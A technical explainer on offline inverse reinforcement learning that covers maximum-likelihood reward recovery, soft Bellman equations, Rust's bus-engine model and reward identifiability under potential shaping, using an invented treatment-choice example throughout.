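# Offline inverse reinforcement learning with learned world models: recovering rewards from expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood

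## Background: experts, rewards and learned models of the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. IRL infers the reward from behaviour instead, so the designer doesn't have to specify it by hand, which is often harder than it sounds. For example, an experienced doctor may treat patients well without being able to state how many days of nausea are worth a slightly lower risk of a stroke.

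Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for it. Two need the expert's complete policy, while the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert behaves optimally, and they found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

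In offline IRL, the observer has only a fixed record of the expert, the person or agent whose decisions are the evidence. The observer cannot ask the expert further questions or experiment in the environment. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) handle this by first learning a model of the environment from data, then looking for the reward under which the expert's recorded actions are most likely.

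### The decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of starting in each state, dynamics P(s′|s,a), a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In inverse reinforcement learning, r is unknown.

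The following example is invented, and its numbers and calculations do not come from any of the works cited. A doctor chooses between two treatments for a sick patient. The safe treatment has reward −1, because it is unpleasant and slow, and always leads to recovery. The risky treatment has reward 0 and leads to harm with probability 0.2 and to recovery otherwise. The patient then stays recovered or harmed forever, with a reward at each step of 0 if recovered and −1 if harmed. The doctor has a choice only in the first state.

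Discounting gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a permanent harm of −1 per step is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. With γ = 0.95, the same harm would be worth −20. IRL methods normally take γ as given, so the analyst decides how much future rewards matter before inference begins.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For the doctor:

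Q(safe) = −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1

Q(risky) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0) = −1.8

A doctor who simply maximised expected reward would choose the safe treatment every time.

One more quantity will matter, the visitation frequency, which measures how much of an agent's discounted time goes to each state and action:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t from 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. A policy's expected discounted reward is Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ), so two policies with the same visitation frequencies have the same expected discounted reward under any reward function.

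### The soft-optimal policy

Assuming that the expert is exactly optimal is awkward when inferring rewards. If the doctor always chooses the safe treatment, we can conclude only that the risky one is no better. This means that 0.9 × 0.2 × (the badness of harm) is at least 1, so the reward for harm could be −5.6 or anything lower. If the doctor occasionally chooses the risky treatment, the assumption holds only if the two treatments are tied.

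Most current methods therefore assume that the expert maximises reward plus entropy. The entropy of a policy in state s is H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with natural logarithms. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The expert's objective becomes the expected value of

Σ γ^t [ r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ]

The solution follows in a few steps, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out in full. Let V(s) be the best achievable value of this new objective from state s, future entropy included. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

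Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

In a given state the expert must then choose probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H(π(·|s)), subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier for the constraint. Hence π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). Dividing by the total gives the probabilities themselves, and putting them back into the objective gives its maximum:

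V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations, and the policy is the soft-optimal policy. The log of the summed exponentials acts as a softened maximum, which lies between the largest Q and that value plus the log of the number of actions. Kang also proves that the equations have exactly one bounded solution. Each application of the equations to a guess for Q multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so a computer can find the solution by iterating from any starting guess if the dynamics are known.

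For two actions the formula reduces to something very simple. The log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference between their Q values. A harmed or recovered patient leaves the doctor nothing to choose, so those states earn no entropy bonus and keep their values of −10 and 0. The log-odds of the safe treatment are therefore

−1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8

and the doctor chooses it in 69% of cases. The average reward is −1.25, against −1 for a doctor who never takes the risk, and the entropy of a 69/31 split adds 0.62, which gives V = −0.63. The visitation frequencies are 0.10 for the ill state, 0.06 for the harmed state and 0.84 for the recovered one.

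If the doctor always chose optimally, the record of choices would give only a lower limit on how bad harm is. Because the doctor is inconsistent, the 69% choice frequency gives a definite figure once the rest of the problem is known. The size of the rewards also reflects how consistent the doctor is. Doubling every reward in the example raises the share of safe choices from 69% to 83% without changing the doctor's ranking of outcomes.

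The inconsistency can be interpreted in more than one way. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a way to model mistakes. Every action has some probability, so no demonstration is impossible, which suits people because they often act suboptimally in complex tasks. Economists derived the same formula differently, in work on "dynamic discrete choice" that goes back to the 1980s. In their model, the agent makes no mistakes. At each decision, every option has a bonus or penalty that the agent sees but the observer does not, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and the agent takes the best option once these are included. Kang proves that, with suitable normalisation, the two accounts lead to identical behaviour, so recorded states and actions cannot distinguish them, however much data there is. In the treatment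 example, the 31% of risky choices may be slips, or they may reflect something about those patients that the doctor saw and the record omits. The difference would matter to a hospital that wanted to automate the decision.

The entropy in this objective is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the maximum-entropy approach to an IRL algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, and their causal version for stochastic environments to 2010. The 2008 model, which does not restrict entropy in this way, makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is correct if each action has only one possible result. Gleave and Toyer show that extending the model to stochastic environments by simply multiplying in the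 transition probabilities produces risk-seeking behaviour, because trajectories with lucky outcomes gain weight as though the agent could choose those outcomes.

In the treatment example, the error lowers the predicted share of safe choices from the causal model's 69% to about 31%. Safe treatment followed by recovery has weight exp(−1) = 0.37, risky treatment followed by recovery has weight 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.80, and risky treatment followed by harm has almost none, so the safe share is 0.37/1.17. Making the harm more severe barely changes this share, because the harmful trajectory already has almost no weight. With the other rewards fixed, no severity of harm would make the prediction match the doctor's actual record.

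### Predicting actions and inferring rewards

An analyst who only wants to predict the doctor's actions does not need to recover the reward. Behaviour cloning treats the record as a classification problem, with states as inputs and actions as labels. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), this requires no knowledge of the dynamics or the reward, and it takes little computation. In the treatment example, it means counting 69 safe choices in 100.

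*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the main weakness of behavior cloning. Training measures the error on states that the expert visited, but a cloned policy that deviates slightly soon reaches states that the expert never visited, where its error may be large. The treatment example avoids this problem because it has only one decision, but it shows that a cloned policy also fails to adjust when the dynamics change. Suppose a new version of the risky drug cuts the chance of harm from 0.2 to 0.05. The cloned policy still predicts 69% safe choices. If we know the reward, we can recalculate the log-odds as −1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = −0.55, and the prediction falls to 37%. Using a recovered reward in new data or under different dynamics is called reward transfer, and it is a major reason to infer rewards.

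Online IRL infers the reward by interacting with the environment or a simulator of it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes the usual loop: guess a reward, train a policy on it, run that policy, compare the result with the expert's behaviour, and adjust the guess. Each round needs new interaction, which is easy to collect for a robot in a simulator. Zeng and colleagues give clinical decisions and autonomous driving as cases where safety rules out such trial and error.

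Offline IRL, like its closest relative, offline reinforcement learning, has to learn from a fixed dataset. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset includes rewards as well as actions, while offline IRL also has to infer the reward. Both face the difficulty Murphy identifies in the offline setting, which is that the data do not show what would have happened after actions that nobody took, and the learner cannot try those actions to find out.

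### Demonstrations, transition data and world models

The calculation uses two kinds of data, which Zeng and colleagues keep separate. Demonstrations are recorded trajectories of the expert and show which actions the expert prefers. Transition data are triples of state, action and next state, and show what actions lead to. In the treatment example, the demonstrations are one doctor's choices, and the transition data could be the outcomes of every patient in the country who received either treatment. The transition data don't have to come from skilled people, because a drug has the same effect whoever prescribes it, provided that the recorded state includes everything relevant about the patient.

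Kang's set-up is much more constrained, because a single log from one expert must serve both purposes. Of a hundred patients seen by this doctor, about 31 would receive a risky treatment and six would be harmed, and the estimate of the risk would depend on those six.

The analyst uses the transition data to build a world model, which is an estimate of the dynamics. When there are few states and actions, Zeng and colleagues use simple frequencies, so if 40 of 200 patients came to harm, the estimated probability of harm is 0.2. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table of frequencies. The model is called "generative" because it can produce samples. It draws a next state given a state and an action, the policy supplies the next action, and repeating these steps produces a simulated trajectory. An algorithm can use such trajectories to test a candidate reward without acting in the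 real environment.

People now often associate the term "world model" with video. Murphy explains that a generative world model predicts the whole next observation, so when observations are images, it becomes a video generator that responds to actions, similar to Sora or Veo 3. Other world models predict only rewards, values or a compressed summary of the future. In offline IRL, the state is often a list of measurements, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, and the generative model samples the next list. In the treatment example, the entire world model is one number, the probability p that the risky treatment causes harm.

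That number sits inside the reward inference. Write B for the badness of harm, so that harm is worth −B. The log-odds of the safe treatment are −1 + 0.9 × p × B, and p and B enter only as a product. Any pair with p × B = 2 gives the same behaviour:

| Probability of harm | Cost of harm per step | Total value of harm | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | −40 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 2 | −20 | 69% |
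| 0.2 | 1 | −10 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −5 | 69% |

A doctor who thinks harm is catastrophic but rare makes the same choices as one who thinks it is moderate and common, if the probability of harm, p, times its badness, B, is the same for both. When the other rewards are known, the choices determine this product, and dividing it by the world model's estimate of p gives B. If the world model estimates the risk at 0.1 when it is really 0.2, the recovered B is twice as large as the doctor's own, but the predicted choices still match the record perfectly.

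Strictly, p in this formula is the doctor's estimate of the risk. Patient records give the risk that patients actually faced, so the division recovers the doctor's view of harm only if the two risks are equal.

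## Choosing the reward that makes the observed actions most likely

Suppose for now that the analyst knows the dynamics exactly. Each candidate reward then has a soft-optimal policy, and that policy gives some probability to the actions that the expert took. Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward whose policy gives those actions the highest probability. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the reward r(s,a;θ), which could be a single number or all the weights of a neural network. The outer level chooses θ to maximise

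L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

where E_expert is an average over the expert's trajectories. The inner level computes π_θ, the soft-optimal policy for the reward r(s,a;θ).

The probability of a trajectory also includes the probabilities of the state transitions, but these do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the maximisation. The factor γ^t makes L a discounted log-likelihood. Gleave and Toyer point out that this discounting amounts to raising each action's probability to the power γ^t, so the result is no longer a true probability. With γ = 0.9, a decision 22 steps into a trajectory counts about a tenth as much as the first one. The discounting also gives the gradient a simple form.

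### The gradient of the likelihood

A change in θ alters the rewards, which alter the values of states, which alter the policy. The gradient can nevertheless be estimated without differentiating through the planning computation. The derivation starts from two facts about the soft-optimal policy: log π_θ(a|s) = Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s), and Q_θ(s,a) = r(s,a;θ) + γE[V_θ(s′)]. Substituting both into the objective gives

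L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t;θ) + γV_θ(s_{t+1}) − V_θ(s_t) ) ]

The value of each later state appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the value of the first state remains:

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t;θ) ] − E[V_θ(s_0)]

The first term is the expert's return under the candidate reward. The second is the highest return plus entropy that any policy could achieve. The expert's entropy does not depend on θ, so maximising L finds the reward under which the expert's return plus entropy is closest to this maximum. Zeng and colleagues state this for rewards that depend only on the state, but the same algebra works for rewards that also depend on the action.

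The remaining step is to differentiate V_θ(s) = log Σ exp Q_θ(s,a). The derivative of a log of summed exponentials is a weighted average, and here the weights are the policy's own probabilities:

∇V_θ(s) = Σ π_θ(a|s) ∇Q_θ(s,a)

∇Q_θ(s,a) = ∇r(s,a;θ) + γE[∇V_θ(s′)]

Substituting these equations into each other repeatedly follows the policy forward in time and adds up ∇r, suitably discounted, at every state and action on the way. The gradient of the likelihood is therefore

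∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t ∇r(s_t,a_t;θ) ] − E_policy[ Σ γ^t ∇r(s_t,a_t;θ) ]

An algorithm can estimate both terms from sampled trajectories. If each state-action pair has its own reward parameter, the gradient is the expert's visitation frequencies minus the policy's, all divided by 1 − γ. Gradient ascent then raises the reward for pairs the expert visits more often than the policy does, and lowers it for pairs the expert visits less often.

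### Gradient steps in the treatment example

In the invented treatment example, suppose the analyst knows the rewards of the two treatments (−1 and 0) and of recovery (0), and has a record of 100 choices, 69 of them safe. The unknown parameter is the reward per step of being harmed. An initial guess of 0 means harm carries no penalty. The log-odds of choosing the safe treatment are then −1, so the model predicts 27% safe choices.

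Under that policy, 73% of patients receive the risky treatment and a fifth of those come to harm, which is 0.146 harmed patients per patient treated. The doctor's actual choices lead to 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.062. Each harmed patient spends 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted steps in the harmed state. The derivative of the reward with respect to the unknown parameter is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the gradient is 9 × (0.062 − 0.146) = −0.76. The model visits harm too often, and the update pushes the reward of harm down. With a step size of 0.5, the first updates are:

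| Updates made | Reward of harm | Predicted safe choices | Harmed per patient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | 0.146 | −0.76 |
| 1 | −0.38 | 42% | 0.116 | −0.48 |
| 2 | −0.62 | 53% | 0.094 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 59% | 0.081 | −0.17 |
| Limit | −1.00 | 69% | 0.062 | 0 |

The log-likelihood per patient rises from −1.00 to −0.62 along the way.

The figure of 0.062 assumes that exactly a fifth of the doctor's risky patients were harmed, but in a real record the number would vary by chance. Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation in the derivation is exact only if the recorded transitions follow the true dynamics, which is a reasonable approximation for large datasets. If nine of the 31 risky patients were harmed instead of about six, an analyst who used that count in the gradient would get a reward of −0.67 and predict 55% safe choices, even though the doctor's choices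 were the same. Calculating the expected harm from the known dynamics avoids this error.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues reached the same gradient from a different starting point. They described each state and action by a list of features φ(s,a), such as whether a patient is harmed, and looked for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any such policy earns the same expected discounted reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. There may be many such policies, so the method takes the one with the highest causal entropy. One formal argument for this choice, which Gleave and Toyer mention, is that it minimises the expected log loss (the average of minus the log of the predicted probability) if an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data.

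The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each feature constraint and maximise

H(π) + θ · ( E_π[Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)] − E_expert[Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)] )

where H(π) is the policy's discounted causal entropy. For fixed θ, the part that depends on the policy is entropy plus a reward of θ · φ(s,a). The best policy is thus the soft-optimal policy for that reward, and the multipliers are the reward's weights. The maximum equals E[V_θ(s_0)] minus the expert's total reward, which is −L(θ). The second half of the method chooses the multipliers that minimise this maximum, so it also maximises the likelihood. Gleave and Toyer show the equivalence for a finite number of time steps, and Zeng and colleagues prove it for the infinite discounted case. In the treatment example, the best log-likelihood of −0.62 is minus the entropy of the doctor's 69/31 split.

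The two methods coincide when the reward is linear in fixed features. The likelihood is then concave, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes approaches a global maximum from any starting point. Several different rewards may share that maximum. When the reward is a neural network, the likelihood is still well defined, but there are no longer fixed features to match. Gleave and Toyer say that the method then loses its maximum-entropy justification but still appears to work well in practice.

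The equivalence also requires the entropy to be causal. Otherwise, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the entropy bonus also rewards randomness in the environment. In the treatment example, this would add about 0.5 (before discounting) to the risky treatment.

### The same model in economics

The economists' agent takes the option with the largest total of value and random shock. Kang's proof that this leads to the soft-optimal policy uses a property of the Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel variable with location ν is below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−ν))). If each action's total is its value Q(s,a) plus an independent shock, the largest total is below x only when all of them are, so the probabilities multiply:

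Pr(largest total ≤ x) = exp( −e^(−x) Σ exp Q(s,a) )

The largest total also has a Gumbel distribution, with location log Σ exp Q(s,a). If the shocks are centred to have mean zero, the expected value of the largest total is log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the same V(s) as before. A short integral shows that action a has the largest total with probability exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft-optimal policy.

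The entropy bonus also has a counterpart, which is the average shock attached to the chosen action. Kang shows that when action a is chosen in state s, its shock averages −log π(a|s). In the example, the doctor chooses the risky treatment when unrecorded factors favour it, and its shock then averages 1.17. When the doctor makes the safe choice, the average is 0.37. Weighted by how often the doctor makes each choice, the two average 0.62, the entropy of the policy.

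In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used such a model to study the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied about ten years of monthly mileage and repair records for 162 buses, and Rust estimated the model on 104 of them. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine, at an operating cost that rises with mileage, or pay to replace it and reset the mileage to zero. The operating cost includes customer goodwill lost through breakdowns. Rust could not observe this loss and had to infer it from Zurcher's decisions.

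A new engine cost about 25% more for the newer buses than for the 1975 models, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust inferred from this that the newer buses' running costs presumably rose faster. In a footnote, Rust described the paper as solving the "inverse" of the usual maintenance problem, eleven years before Russell posed inverse reinforcement learning.

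Rust's nested fixed-point method implements the two levels directly. The outer loop searches over cost parameters. For each candidate, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations to convergence (the solution is the "fixed point"), and the resulting choice probabilities give the likelihood. The method also needs the dynamics, which Rust could estimate separately, using the odometer readings. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) reproduces this for the 37 buses from 1975, with mileage divided into bins of 5,000 miles. The world model here consists of just three monthly frequencies: a bus stayed in its bin 39% of the time, moved up one bin 59% of the time and moved up two bins 1% of the time.

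For the same buses, the estimated replacement cost is 10.075 and the estimated running cost is 0.0023 per month for each 5,000-mile bin of mileage. These units are arbitrary, but Rust also had the average replacement bill for this group, $7,513. Dividing $7,513 by 10.075 gives about $746 per unit. The running cost is then about $1.70 a month per 5,000 miles, or $68 a month for an engine with 200,000 miles.

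Rust fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 and compared the fit with that of a model with a factor of 0, which describes a manager who ignores the future. He wrote that the data clearly reject the second model, but the p-value was 0.053. Ferrall found errors in the original data processing and obtained 0.078 for this test. A fuller replication of all six of Rust's main tests, whose data are archived as *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, produced p-values essentially the same as the originals. With either p-value, thousands of monthly decisions provide only modest evidence that Zurcher planned ahead at all. An analyst who fixes the discount factor in advance therefore makes an assumption that the data may barely test.

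The nested method requires a lot of computation on large problems. Kang notes that each pass of the inner loop must cover every state and action, and that the number of passes grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Rust's model had 90 mileage bins, but a problem with ten measurements, each divided into 90 levels, would have more than 10^19 states.

Hotz and Miller published a shortcut in 1993. As Kang explains, the formula for the policy rearranges to V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s), and the record gives an estimate of π(a|s). If the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state, then for that action

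V(s) = r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + γE[V(s′)]

This equation is linear in V, so the analyst can solve it once, without searching over rewards or recomputing a policy for each one. The other rewards then follow from r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

The same rearrangement solves the treatment example. The safe choices give V = −1 − log 0.69 = −0.63 for the ill state. The risky treatment then has value −0.63 + log 0.31 = −1.80. Its immediate reward is 0 and it causes harm with probability 0.2, so harm has a total value of −1.80 / (0.9 × 0.2) = −10, or −1 per step.

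The shortcut relies on good estimates of how often the expert takes each action in each state. If the record contained only ten patients and all of them received the safe treatment, the calculation would require the logarithm of zero. The shortcut also relies heavily on the dynamics. In large problems the analyst approximates V by simulating many steps ahead, and Kang points out that errors in the estimated dynamics carry through the whole simulation.

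### Updating the policy and the reward in alternation

Zeng (2025), in *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, says that econometric models of behaviour motivated the maximum-likelihood framework. The 2022 algorithm keeps Rust's two levels but does not solve the inner one to convergence. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a).
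3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's record and one from the new policy.
4. Move θ in the direction of the expert's discounted reward gradients minus the policy's.

The policy in step 3 is not yet optimal for the current reward, so the estimated gradient is biased. Zeng and colleagues show that this bias stays small if the reward changes slowly enough. In each round, the error in Q is multiplied by γ and then grows by at most a constant multiple of the latest change in θ. With reward steps proportional to 1/√K in a run of K rounds, the average squared gradient is at most of order 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

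For a neural network, this guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the likelihood is locally flat, which may not be the best reward. The proof also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy. Permanent harm, as in the treatment example, violates this assumption, although the gradient formula does not depend on it.

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a single expert trajectory for each robot. They compared it with behaviour cloning and several other methods, of which the strongest was usually f-IRL, which tries to match the distribution of states that the expert visits. The scores are total rewards averaged over six runs:

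| Robot | Behaviour cloning | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, reward on states | Maximum likelihood, reward on states and actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

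The maximum-likelihood approach outperforms behaviour cloning by a wide margin, but its advantage over f-IRL is much less certain because it is smaller than the variation between runs on most of the robots. f-IRL scored higher than both maximum-likelihood versions on Humanoid with ten expert trajectories.

A second experiment tested reward transfer. The researchers inferred a reward from a normal four-legged "ant" robot, then used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. The reward depended only on the state, because a reward for particular leg movements would be of little use to a robot that cannot make them. The disabled ant scored 188 with the inferred reward, 156 with f-IRL's reward and 320 with the true reward. The inferred reward was useful under different dynamics, but the ant's score was about 40% lower than with the true reward.

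In all these experiments, the algorithm ran each new policy in the simulator to generate the trajectories needed for the second term of the gradient. Zeng and colleagues call this need for online interaction a limitation, and their later offline method samples those trajectories from a learned world model instead.

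## Which parts of a reward can be recovered from behaviour

So far, the only unknown reward in the treatment example has been that of being harmed. If all the rewards are unknown, many combinations fit the doctor's choices equally well, even if the analyst has unlimited demonstrations of the same kind, knows the dynamics exactly and is right that the doctor follows a soft-optimal policy. A reward is identifiable if the demonstrations determine it uniquely under these conditions.

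With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the n missing numbers correspond to the values of the n states, which the expert's behaviour does not constrain.

### Potential shaping

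Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds a function of the current state, Φ(s), to the reward and subtracts the discounted average of Φ in the next state. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel on average, except for Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect.

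To prove that the policy stays the same, let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equations for r, and try Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) for r′. Adding the same number to every action's value adds it to the log of the summed exponentials, so V′(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Then

r′(s,a) + γE[V′(s′)] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) + γE[V(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) = Q′(s,a)

so Q′ solves the equations for r′, and they have only one bounded solution. The policy exp(Q′ − V′) equals exp(Q − V), because Φ(s) cancels.

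Potential shaping is also the only ambiguity. If r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, then Q₁ − V₁ and Q₂ − V₂ both equal log π(a|s). Writing each Q as reward plus discounted future value and rearranging gives

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], with Φ = V₁ − V₂

Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved it for experts who maximise reward plus entropy. The policy shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of that advantage is immediate and how much comes later.

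If Φ is the same in every state, shaping adds the same constant to every reward. This changes no choices under any dynamics, so researchers usually count a reward as identifiable if only an additive constant remains unknown.

### What shaping does to the treatment example

Let Φ be 10 in the harmed state and 0 elsewhere. The reward for each step of harm changes from −1 to −1 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so harm is no longer penalised. The immediate reward for the risky treatment falls from 0 to −0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = −1.8. The log-odds of the safe treatment are −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, as before. The shifted reward describes a doctor who dislikes prescribing the risky drug but does not care what happens to the patient afterwards.

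If the probability of harm rises to 0.5, the true reward gives log-odds of −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, or 97% safe choices. The shifted reward still charges 1.8 for the risky treatment, whatever the risk, so it gives 69%. A hospital that automated the decision using the shifted reward would harm 15.5% of its patients instead of 1.5%. With Φ = 20, harm even has a positive reward:

| Φ in the harmed state | Reward per step of harm | Immediate reward of risky treatment | Safe choices at risk 0.2 | Safe choices at risk 0.5 |
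|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1 | 0 | 69% | 97% |
| 10 | 0 | −1.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 | 1 | −3.6 | 69% | 13% |

A maximum-likelihood algorithm will still return one specific reward, which depends partly on the initial guess. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping does not change the difference in total reward between any two sets of visitation frequencies. When each state-action pair has its own parameter, the gradient is proportional to the difference between two such sets of frequencies, so it never moves the reward in a shaping direction, and any shaping in the initial guess remains.

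In the treatment example, gradient ascent starting from zero for all four rewards ends at 0.09 for the safe treatment, −0.09 for the risky one, 0.17 for recovery and −0.17 for harm. The fit is perfect, but the safe treatment looks more pleasant than the risky one, and the gap between recovery and harm is about a third of its true size. At a risk of 0.5, this reward predicts that the safe treatment is chosen 85% of the time.

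### Strictly optimal experts

An expert who always takes the best action reveals much less about the reward than a soft-optimal expert does. Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. If each state has a single best action, giving that action any positive reward and the others zero also fits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward fits exactly when the expert's actions have the highest value in their states and all other actions have lower values, by any amount. A soft-optimal expert's action probabilities also determine how much lower each value is.

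Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change a strictly optimal policy either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. They call this ambiguity and that of constant rewards "representational", because no experiment can remove them. They call the rest "experimental", because observing the expert in other environments can remove it.

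Rescaling the rewards changes a soft-optimal policy, but their scale can be recovered from behaviour only because the analyst has set the weight on entropy to 1. Doubling both the rewards and that weight would leave the policy unchanged, so the scale of a recovered reward depends on an assumption about how random the expert is.

### Anchor actions

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, the anchor action. This is the assumption behind Hotz and Miller's shortcut, and it makes the whole reward identifiable. Suppose two rewards fit the policy and agree on the anchor action a_s in each state s. They can differ only by shaping, so

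Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)], where the expert takes a_s in s

Let M be the largest absolute value of Φ in any state. The right-hand side is at most γM in absolute value, so M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be zero, and the two rewards are the same.

A natural anchor is an action such as leaving a market, after which nothing further happens, but often no such action exists. The doctor has no choice of action once a patient is harmed, so the only possible anchor in that state is the reward of harm itself, which the analyst wants to find. The earlier calculations avoided this problem by assuming that the rewards of both treatments and of recovery were known. These three rewards determined the three values of Φ.

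Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because, for any soft-optimal behaviour, some reward that satisfies the assumption will fit. This is true under the original dynamics, but when the reward is transferred to new dynamics, the anchor's value is a factual claim that may be wrong. An analyst who normalised the reward of harm to 0, and set the safe treatment to −1 and recovery to 0, would recover exactly the Φ = 10 reward in the table, and nothing in the record would contradict it.

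### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This allows only shaping for which every action in a given state leads to the same expected Φ. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant functions Φ meet this condition. Roughly, this requires the actions to have sufficiently different consequences.

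Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, relies on the state-only assumption. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of the current policy, while the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier gives each transition a score

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

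and estimates the probability that it came from the expert as exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)). The function g is supposed to be the reward, while h absorbs any shaping.

Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly, the policy matches the expert's and the classifier must give every transition a probability of one half. f then equals log π(a|s), which an analyst could also estimate by counting the expert's actions. Separating f into a reward and a shaping term also requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that each action have a single possible result, and that the environment link its states closely enough.

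The linking condition comes from the separation argument. Write δ = g − r and Δ = h − V for the errors in the two functions. When f = log π, every possible transition satisfies

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

If two states can both follow s, this equation implies that Δ has the same value in both. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, Δ is constant, and so is δ. AIRL then recovers the reward up to a constant.

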